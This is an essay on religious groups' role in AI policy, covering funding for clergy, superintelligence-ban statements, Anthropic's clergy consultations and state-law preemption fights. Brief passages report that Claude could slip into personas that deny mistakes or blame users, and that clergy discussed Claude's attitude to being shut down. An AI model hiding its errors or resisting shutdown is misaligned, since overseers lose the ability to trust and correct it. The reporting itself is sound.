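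The institute had its closest access to the Vatican in September 2025, when Benanti led a working group that included Tegmark, Russell, Bengio and Hinton. The group wrote an appeal asking Pope Leo for "moral red lines", including a prohibition on superintelligence. Eight months later, Leo published an encyclical that doesn't mention superintelligence. Benanti was more receptive, and two of the conditions he set out for superintelligence in December 2025 closely matched the October statement.

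The Future of Life Institute also funds religious work on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, and the institute chose sixteen projects. They include a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, training for Reform rabbis, and a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries. Applicants had to propose moral red lines of their own choosing, and they could not spend the money on lobbying or political candidates.

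Both sides hope to gain from these alliances. The institute points out that about 84 percent of the world's people follow a traditional religion, while most people making decisions about AI don't. The clergy get money, teaching materials and access to experts. One grant pays for guides for evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). A Catholic theologian who took a job at the Future of Life Institute told Camosy, in *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI*, that he had felt like an athlete on the sidelines and wanted to act on Catholic social teaching as well as study it.

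This money suggests the coalition was less spontaneous than it looked. Faith Matters, which endorsed the March declaration, runs an AI initiative for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $174,000, according to the institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). New Polity endorsed the declaration too and later won a grant. The institute is also a donor to the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this in its coverage, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer ran the review that criticized Leo for ignoring superintelligence.

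None of this shows that anyone changed their beliefs for a grant. The institute had good reason to fund people who already agreed with it, and several of the winning projects have little to do with superintelligence. One is a curriculum on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI from Wheaton College, an evangelical college. But a religious group that wanted superintelligence built quickly would have had little chance of winning, so we can't infer from the list of winners what religious people in general think.

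### How three people reach the same demand

Imagine that an evangelical pastor, a Catholic who organizes warehouse workers and a computer scientist with no religion all sign the October statement.

The pastor reasons from stewardship:

1. God made people in his image and put them in charge of the earth.
2. They will answer to God for it, so they must not hand control to something they can't correct.
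3. Nobody knows how to correct a superintelligent machine, so nobody should build one yet.

The union organizer reasons from work:

1. Work gives people dignity, and the economy should serve them, as popes have taught since 1891.
2. Workers can bargain because employers need them. A machine that did nearly every job would end that, and its owners could keep the gains.
3. No government has a plan to share those gains, and nobody has asked workers whether they accept the change, so nobody should build the machine yet.

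The scientist reasons from risk:

1. Training can give a system goals that nobody intended, and tests can miss them.
2. People can correct a faulty chatbot, but perhaps not a faulty superintelligence.
3. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that building one now would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives.
4. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even a superintelligence that ended death altogether would have to arrive about thirteen years sooner to make up for that risk (800 ÷ 60). If a shorter delay would make it safe, companies should wait.

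The organizer's argument would still hold if the machine obeyed its owners perfectly, while the scientist could drop her objection if researchers proved they could control the machine, whatever happened to wages. The October statement suits them both because its two conditions are scientific consensus, which addresses her worry, and public support, which gives his members a say.

The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a similar agreement in the 1940s, when people with opposed ideologies drew up a list of human rights. They could agree on the list, he said, as long as nobody asked them why. This approach works for a prohibition, because allies can support the same ban for different reasons, but it works less well once they have to decide what to do next.

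| Next question | Pastor | Union organizer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May a laboratory use a safe AI system to speed up research that destroys human embryos?** | No, an embryo bears God's image | No, for much the same reason | Perhaps, within legal limits |
| **Should the law protect an AI system that might have feelings?** | No, only people have that status | No, and a company could use the law to escape blame | Perhaps, if the evidence were good |
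| **If China is close to superintelligence, should America build it first?** | Perhaps, to protect religious freedom | No, he wants a treaty that also protects workers | No, neither country could control it |

Other pastors, organizers and scientists would answer differently, but these three people's answers follow naturally from the reasons each began with. The two Christians agree about embryos, and only the pastor considers a race with China.

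AI welfare is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally and what people would then owe them. The March declaration says that the law must not grant AI personhood and that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". An evangelical pastor who thinks no machine could deserve personhood can endorse the design rule as a harmless precaution, while a scientist can endorse it because she thinks one might. If a company built such a machine anyway, the scientist might decide that the legal ban was unjust to it, but the pastor would not.

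### The Minerva Dialogues

The Vatican's ties with AI companies are older than its ties with the safety campaign. Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest, founded the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly private meeting of clergy and technology executives that began in about 2016 at a monastery in Rome. Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024) names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the participants. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also had private audiences with Pope Francis.

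The group has no website, and its rules protect participants' anonymity. Executives can therefore admit doubts without linking their companies to the Church, but outsiders can't tell whether a bishop's advice ever changed a product. Brendan McGuire, a priest and former engineer in Silicon Valley, told Crux that small one-on-one talks with several companies had also been going on for seven to nine years (*Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI*, 2026). Philip Larrey, another priest who often meets AI developers, said in 2024 that there was no unified or organized effort, just individuals using their friendships and networks.

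### Anthropic asks the clergy

In October 2025 a colleague introduced Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, to Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah. Olah is an atheist but was "looking for Catholic voices", according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). Camosy put him in touch with Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, who visited Anthropic that December with McGuire. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the "constitution" for its model Claude, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. It credited Green, McGuire and the Vatican official Bishop Paul Tighe among the outside commenters.

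About 15 Christian leaders spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters in late March. According to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026), they discussed how Claude should talk to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be called a "child of God". One participant said some staff didn't want to rule out that they were creating a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found that idea unhelpful. A meeting in late April included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians.

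Green said the internet contains little forgiveness, so a model trained on its text may not learn that forgiveness is possible. Researchers had told the group that Claude could slip into bad "personas" that denied their mistakes or blamed the user. The religious leaders' practical advice included giving Claude something like confession, in which it could admit a fault and receive forgiveness. This makes sense even if Claude has no soul, because a system that has learned to hide its errors is dangerous.

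Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes one experiment. Scholars of character formation had talked about mentors who act as an outside conscience, so researchers gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before actions with serious consequences, and it misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The experiment is the clearest sign that the consultations produced something engineers could use.

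The March declaration's signers reject AI personhood, whereas Anthropic's guests discussed whether Claude has moral status. AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics, has links to both efforts. Its executive director attended Anthropic's meetings, its co-founder endorsed the declaration, and the group is a partner in the project for churches and mosques that the Future of Life Institute funds.

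### Olah at the Vatican

The relationship became public on May 25, 2026, when Olah appeared beside Pope Leo. He began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, faces commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. In *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" and for critics who would tell the companies when they were failing.

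Olah said he wanted the Church's help with three subjects. The first was how to share the gains from AI with poor countries, for which he said no mechanism exists. The second was what a good life would look like for families surrounded by AI. The third was the nature of the models. He said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he didn't know what this meant. Leo, who shared the stage with him, had just published a document stating that AI systems do not undergo experiences.

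Olah described a conviction he had found across religious traditions that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". He never asked the Church whether companies should be building these systems at all. Someone who wants a prohibition would reject the premise that the technology is coming.

### Allies inside the labs, or moral cover?

Camosy makes the strongest case for working with the AI companies. Like Ransbotham, the business professor, he sees them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026) that transhumanists have a foothold there, but many people at the AI labs share the Church's view of human beings. In June 2026, more than 300 people, some of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, came to a Silicon Valley parish on a Saturday morning to discuss the encyclical. He writes in Religion News Service's *Pope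 Leo, come to Silicon Valley* (2026) that several religious employees felt deep apprehension about what their companies were doing.

Camosy wants Pope Leo to visit Silicon Valley and bring together the leading labs, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. More than one lab employee had told him there was no neutral place to publicly test competing claims about AI's dangers. The Church could offer one, since it sells no AI and has long experience dealing with China.

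Employees who spend a Saturday morning on an encyclical are not typical, so the event is weak evidence about the labs as a whole. The nearly 1,400 employees who asked the US government in September to support a slowdown are better evidence that Camosy has found a real constituency. But sympathetic employees can't get a company out of a prisoner's dilemma, because their managers would still fear being overtaken. Employees could help most by telling governments and inspectors what is happening inside the labs, and a papal visit might encourage them to do so.

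Critics call the relationship "ethics washing" or "pope-washing", meaning that a company borrows the Church's good name to distract from its own conduct. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist, welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics but thought unease about Olah's appearance was valid. He worried that the appearance might seem to endorse superintelligent AI as long as people can understand its thinking, when nobody yet knows how to control it. Some of the Christians at the March meeting initially wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, because it was fighting the Trump administration at the time.

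The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Camosy and 13 other Catholic moral theologians filed a court brief supporting the company. Camosy can fairly say they were defending the Church's position. He writes in America (2026) that Catholic leaders had spoken against autonomous weapons since at least 2013, well before Anthropic existed.

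Green insists that the company is sincere, and all four participants who spoke to The Washington Post agreed. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says it may make more sense to judge companies by what they do and what their business model encourages than by their sincerity. Green's own experience supports her view. He worked with Google and other companies on ethics materials around 2018, and admits that such efforts didn't always seem to make a difference.

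I think Véliz is right, and by her standard the evidence is weak. The reminder tool is useful but costs Anthropic almost nothing. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon was expensive, but nobody has shown that clergy caused it. Neither the company nor its guests seem to have described a case in which religious advice made it delay or cancel a model. Until they do, clergy who advise Anthropic can reasonably say they are improving Claude's behavior, but not that they are restraining the AI race.

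The clergy could reduce the risk of providing moral cover by publishing their advice and whether the company followed it, paying their own expenses, and continuing to criticize the company in public. The same precautions would suit religious groups that take grants from the Future of Life Institute.

### Religious allies of faster development

Religious supporters of faster AI development don't seem to have produced a joint declaration on the scale of the October statement. They work mostly through business and political connections. Peter Thiel, the investor who fears that regulators will serve the Antichrist, is close to Vice President JD Vance, and his company Palantir has contracts with the Trump administration. Pat Gelsinger, who used to run Intel, chairs the church technology company Gloo. Thiel opposes the regulation that safety campaigners want, but Gloo could build its Christian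 AI under strict rules.

Vance, a Catholic, has said that the American government is not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that the Church is. This is generous to the Church, but it also lets an official praise the pope without acting against AI companies.

Johnnie Moore told Trump that America must win the AI race, and has since signed two documents that would prohibit the most powerful systems the race might produce. Neither document explains how to get China to stop developing such systems as well.

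## What do religious groups ask governments to do about AI, and has it had any effect?

Religious groups have made at least seven demands of governments about AI. Most are about harms that people already suffer, and only a few would make it less likely that a company loses control of a powerful system. Religious groups have been on the winning side of some political fights over AI, but nobody has shown that any bill passed or failed because of them.

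The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) wrote to Congress about AI on June 9, 2025, and has since set out its position in a one-page document, *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity*. Two weeks after the bishops' letter, an interfaith working group called the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) wrote to congressional leaders to defend states' right to regulate AI. In December 2026, more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders signed a statement against giving AI the legal status of a person, according to WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026).

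| Demand | Who has made it, and where | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on autonomous weapons** | Pope Leo, encyclical (May 2026); World Council of Churches | Unaccountable killing now, automated war later |
| **An international framework against an AI arms race** | Pope Leo, encyclical, paragraph 200 | Mainly war |
| **Protection of children from chatbots** | US bishops, ten steps; interfaith letter (June 2025) | Present harm |
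| **Help for workers** | Pope Leo, encyclical; US bishops, ten steps | Present harm |
| **State power to regulate AI** | Interfaith letters (June and November 2025) | Mainly present harm |
| **Slower development** | Pope Leo, encyclical, paragraph 106; individual signers of the superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Present harm for Leo, catastrophe for the signers |
| **No AI personhood** | Interfaith statement (December 2026) | Present harm |

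### How specific the demands are

Catholic leaders have asked governments for more than a decade to ban weapons that choose human targets themselves, but no treaty does so yet. The demand is clear enough to test, since a government either allows such weapons or doesn't. The US bishops' request is much looser. They ask that people be responsible for decisions and that countries cooperate, but they don't name a weapon, a treaty or an agency. The Christian and Jewish leaders who signed a statement in Rome in October 2025 were a little more practical, because they also called for independent evaluation, Christian Daily reports.

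Protecting children is the easiest demand for legislators to act on, because they can write an age limit into law. The Logos & Sofia signers want the law to keep children out of "predatory digital environments" and to stop people from using AI to make pornographic images of others without their consent.

The demands about work are weaker. The same signers want to defend workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making", which would help a warehouse worker fired by software but not a translator replaced by AI. Leo asks companies to protect jobs before they automate, and the bishops ask everyone to "promote the dignity of work". No religious body seems to have proposed a program for displaced workers and said what it would cost.

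Catholic specialists have mostly endorsed the industry's own proposals for slowing down AI. One commended Anthropic when it called for "a meaningful slowdown or pause" in advanced AI in June 2026 (Christian, 2026, *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI*). Pope Leo had spoken of a pause earlier than most. But no denomination seems to have formally asked a government to stop companies from training more powerful systems.

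The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), the forum's first formal policy document on AI, follows the same pattern. It lists religious leaders' warnings about AI's effects on human relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom, personhood, the environment and warfare. Loss of control isn't on that list, although five months earlier the forum's association had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

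Religious groups have probably done the most about catastrophic risk by defending state AI laws, though this was largely a side effect. The faith leaders who wrote to Congress were concerned about children, workers and local democracy. But California now requires the largest developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). A federal ban on state AI laws could have blocked that rule along with the rules on chatbots.

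### The statement against AI personhood

The Faith Family Technology Network, founded in 2025 and sponsored by the Institute for Family Studies, issued the statement *Against Personhood for AI* in December 2026. *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (Christian, 2026) reports that the signers were protesting moves in Delaware and Argentina to recognize companies run by AI agents. The signers affirm that imitating human traits doesn't make something a person, that AI systems are "made, not born", and that these systems have no rights.

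Companies are already legal persons, and these proposals concern who may run them, so recognizing an AI-run company is not quite the same as making an AI system a person. The signers still see it as a step toward AI personhood. INFOVATICANA's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026) reports their main objections: AI companies could escape liability for their products, romances with machines would come to seem normal and weaken the family, and treating intelligence as the basis of personhood would dehumanize people with mental disabilities.

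The strongest argument is about liability, and it doesn't depend on theology. Suppose an AI agent runs a company that sells medical advice and has $5,000 in the bank. A patient follows its advice and loses a kidney. She can sue the company, but it can't pay the damages, and the people who set it up will say they made none of the decisions. Owners already use companies with few assets to avoid liability, and judges can sometimes hold them responsible anyway, but that is harder when no human made the harmful decision.

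"Made, not born" is less convincing as a test. Catholic bishops believe that a child conceived in a laboratory dish is fully a person, although technicians helped make her. They would answer that she still comes from human parents, but then the test is her parentage rather than how she came into being. The test also doesn't settle what people would owe a machine that could suffer. Many countries protect animals from cruelty without treating them as persons, and a legislator who agreed with the whole statement could do the same for AI.

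Catastrophic risk is another reason to oppose AI-run companies. An AI agent that could own money, sign contracts and hire people without a human in charge would be harder to stop if it began to do harm. This isn't among the reasons INFOVATICANA reports, but it could lead AI safety campaigners to support the same law.

INFOVATICANA counted nearly 150 signers, while WORLD counted more than 200. The signers include Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, Protestants, Jews, Muslims, and senior staff from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The heads of the Catholic conferences of Missouri, Minnesota and California also signed. These conferences represent the bishops in state politics, so they could take the demand to their legislatures. The statement is too recent to have had a measurable effect in Delaware or Argentina.

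### Who does the lobbying

The US bishops set up a task force on AI in September 2026 and were meeting technology leaders and engaging lawmakers, according to *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026). It is called the Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, according to Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'*. Its chairman, Bishop Oscar Cantú, leads the diocese of San José, which covers much of Silicon Valley. On November 29 the bishops' conference released a video in which Cantú and three other bishops discussed AI and what Catholics in their dioceses had told them about it. So far, the meetings are evidence that the bishops have access, but not that anyone has changed a bill or a product at their request.

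Evangelicals and interfaith groups have relied more on letters. The list of signers on the Logos & Sofia coalition's June 2025 letter had twelve entries, including an imam at Duke University, the leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. MacKenzie reports in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* that by November, 43 faith leaders had signed a similar letter led by the Word & Wisdom coalition. The two letters share whole sentences.

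The Faith Family Technology Network works more privately, through a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders (Chow, 2025, *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*). Michael Toscano, who runs the network with Brad Littlejohn, believes that AI will turn out badly if its developers ignore the wisdom of religious communities.

The same few people appear in many of these efforts. Kim signed the June 2025 letter and two statements in October, and his association joined an appeal to the House to rein in chatbots. Charles Camosy, the theologian who introduced Anthropic to Catholic ethicists, belongs to the bishops' task force and signed the statement on personhood. A legislator who receives five letters may be hearing from fewer independent voices than it seems. But these people represent real constituencies, and their persistence probably matters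 more than a long list of signatures that nobody follows up.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption is when a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a provision that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then tied federal broadband money to the ban. On June 23, the Logos & Sofia signers asked Congress to remove the ban and called the broadband condition "coercion". Eight days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

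The size of that victory makes it harder to credit any one group. Even if the letter persuaded twenty senators, far more than is likely, the ban would still have lost 79 to 21 without it. Insurance Journal attributes the result to the state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties who rallied against the ban, and doesn't mention religious groups.

But the ban had looked much more likely to survive a few days earlier. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had agreed to a compromise that would have kept a shorter version. She then withdrew her support, and almost everyone else abandoned the ban too. It therefore matters most who influenced a handful of Republicans that weekend. Chow reports that members of the Faith Family Technology Network were in private contact with the team behind *War Room*, Steve Bannon's podcast, which was a major right-wing opponent of the ban.

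The religious network could plausibly have influenced Republican senators this way. But Bannon and Blackburn had their own reasons to oppose the technology companies. Blackburn, for example, wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations. Showing that the network mattered would require a senator or an aide to say that its arguments made a difference.

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. This time Trump backed them. Within two days, Congress received the letter from 43 faith leaders, another from more than 290 state lawmakers (MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*), and a third from 36 state attorneys general (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) also voted by a large majority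 to oppose preemption. Congress passed the defense bill without it.

Unlike the other groups, the faith leaders held no official power, but they could reach people that some of those groups couldn't. Progressive Democrats, for example, have little influence on conservative Republicans. The November letter brought together the Jewish Earth Alliance and Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal organization. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, are guided by their faith and listen to faith leaders. His organization published the letter, so he has an interest in making this claim, but he would also know which of its allies get meetings.

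Religious groups and their allies have not stopped federal efforts to block state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and again used broadband money to pressure states. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

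### A bill on AI companions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in October 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. According to Chow, the Faith Family Technology Network put together a working group that shaped the bill's final text.

This is the most direct evidence of religious influence on AI legislation, because it concerns the wording of a particular bill. Comparing the drafts from before and after the working group met would show which clauses changed and whether the network had asked for those changes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The claim is also about the achievements of a group that benefits from being seen as influential.

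Even if the claim is entirely right, Hawley would probably have written a bill anyway. He had attacked technology companies for years, and a month before he introduced the bill, parents had told his Senate subcommittee about children harmed by chatbots. The Catholic priest Michael Baggot had counseled one of those parents, Megan Garcia, whose son had killed himself. Democrats also co-sponsored the bill, so child safety already had support in both parties. The network more plausibly affected the bill's contents than whether it existed. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

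Garcia's case also shows why religious influence is hard to isolate. Baggot advised her as a priest, and both later backed the March 2026 declaration. But senators listened to her because of what happened to her son, and would presumably have listened to a mother with no religion.

### Lawmakers who cite the encyclical

A month after Leo published the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Catholic policy experts said it was coming up in discussions of children's online safety and labor rules in Congress and state legislatures (Flores 2026, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). One of the people Flores cites, Anthony Granado, is a senior official of the bishops' conference whose job includes encouraging these discussions. In September, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley endorsed the encyclical (McLellan 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman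 latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*).

An endorsement is weak evidence of influence. A politician who already wants to regulate AI benefits from quoting a popular pope, and would probably have quoted another authority if Leo had written about something else. Legislators were also working on AI long before the encyclical. In 2025, all fifty states introduced bills on AI and 38 adopted a total of around 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

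Most Americans also wanted more regulation. In a September CNN poll reported by Scanlon (2026) in *Washington Letter*, 71 percent said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Legislators following public opinion would therefore support much the same bill as those following the pope.

Better evidence of the encyclical's influence would be a member of Congress who opposed a rule, then supported it after reading the encyclical or meeting a bishop. Catholic Republicans are the most likely candidates. Breaking with the president would hurt them politically, so they have less reason to quote Leo for show. No such case seems to be on record. The encyclical's influence may also take years to appear, as *Rerum Novarum*'s did.

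It is also hard to tell how much effect religious appeals have had on the technology industry. In late 2026, technology leaders announced ten principles for AI that Christian says "echo" Leo's call to put human dignity at the center. But companies had used similar language in the Rome Call six years earlier, and they can adopt voluntary principles without changing much.

### Resistance

The Trump administration has not adopted Pope Leo's position on AI, which Vice President JD Vance praised and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum dismissed. *Pope Leo calls for AI safeguards* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in the week around September 29, 2026, Leo said people should take safety concerns about AI seriously, while Trump pressed for faster development and more data centers. Trump also met technology executives at the White House and said they had agreed to establish voluntary safety measures. Leo's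 encyclical instead asks for law and independent oversight, which companies can't drop when they become inconvenient.

The disagreement is partly about China. TIME reported in 2025 that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the race to artificial general intelligence, and that many of the president's AI advisers dismissed the risks of misaligned systems. Someone who holds both views will see a papal appeal for restraint as a request that America lose the race.

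Business groups and their allies make a more practical case against state laws. In January 2026, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity and other organizations asked Congress for a temporary federal override. The group's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules endangers national security, and that companies need one predictable standard while Congress works out a lasting one. The point about cost is fair, since a small company can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress might never write the lasting standard, and then the override would leave nothing in place of the state laws. The faith leaders who signed Logos & Sofia had anticipated this argument, and they support a strong federal framework as long as it adds to the states' protections and doesn't replace them.

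Some religious leaders prefer light regulation, or at least don't want to be seen asking for more. The evangelicals who wrote to Trump in May 2025 asked for an advisory council, not regulation. The signers included Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*. Peter Thiel goes much further and links regulation to the Antichrist, which has put off some conservative Christians. Andrea Sparks, who campaigns in Texas against online child exploitation, told Chow that Thiel's argument "blew my mind", because she thinks AI companions draw people away from loving God and one another.

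Littlejohn thinks that more conservative Christians are noticing that they disagree with the administration about AI, and that their numbers could weaken politicians who want no limits on it. Chow puts white evangelicals at roughly a quarter of American voters. But a large group has little leverage on an issue it doesn't vote on, and Scanlon found that less than 1 percent of voters in a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their decision. The pollsters noted that warnings from technology executives had changed the news after interviewing ended, so the figure may have risen since.

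The next Congress could give religious groups a harder task than opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress writes one, religious groups will have to say what it should require of the companies building the most powerful systems, not only what they oppose. The bishops' ten steps and the interfaith letters don't include any test that such a system would have to pass.
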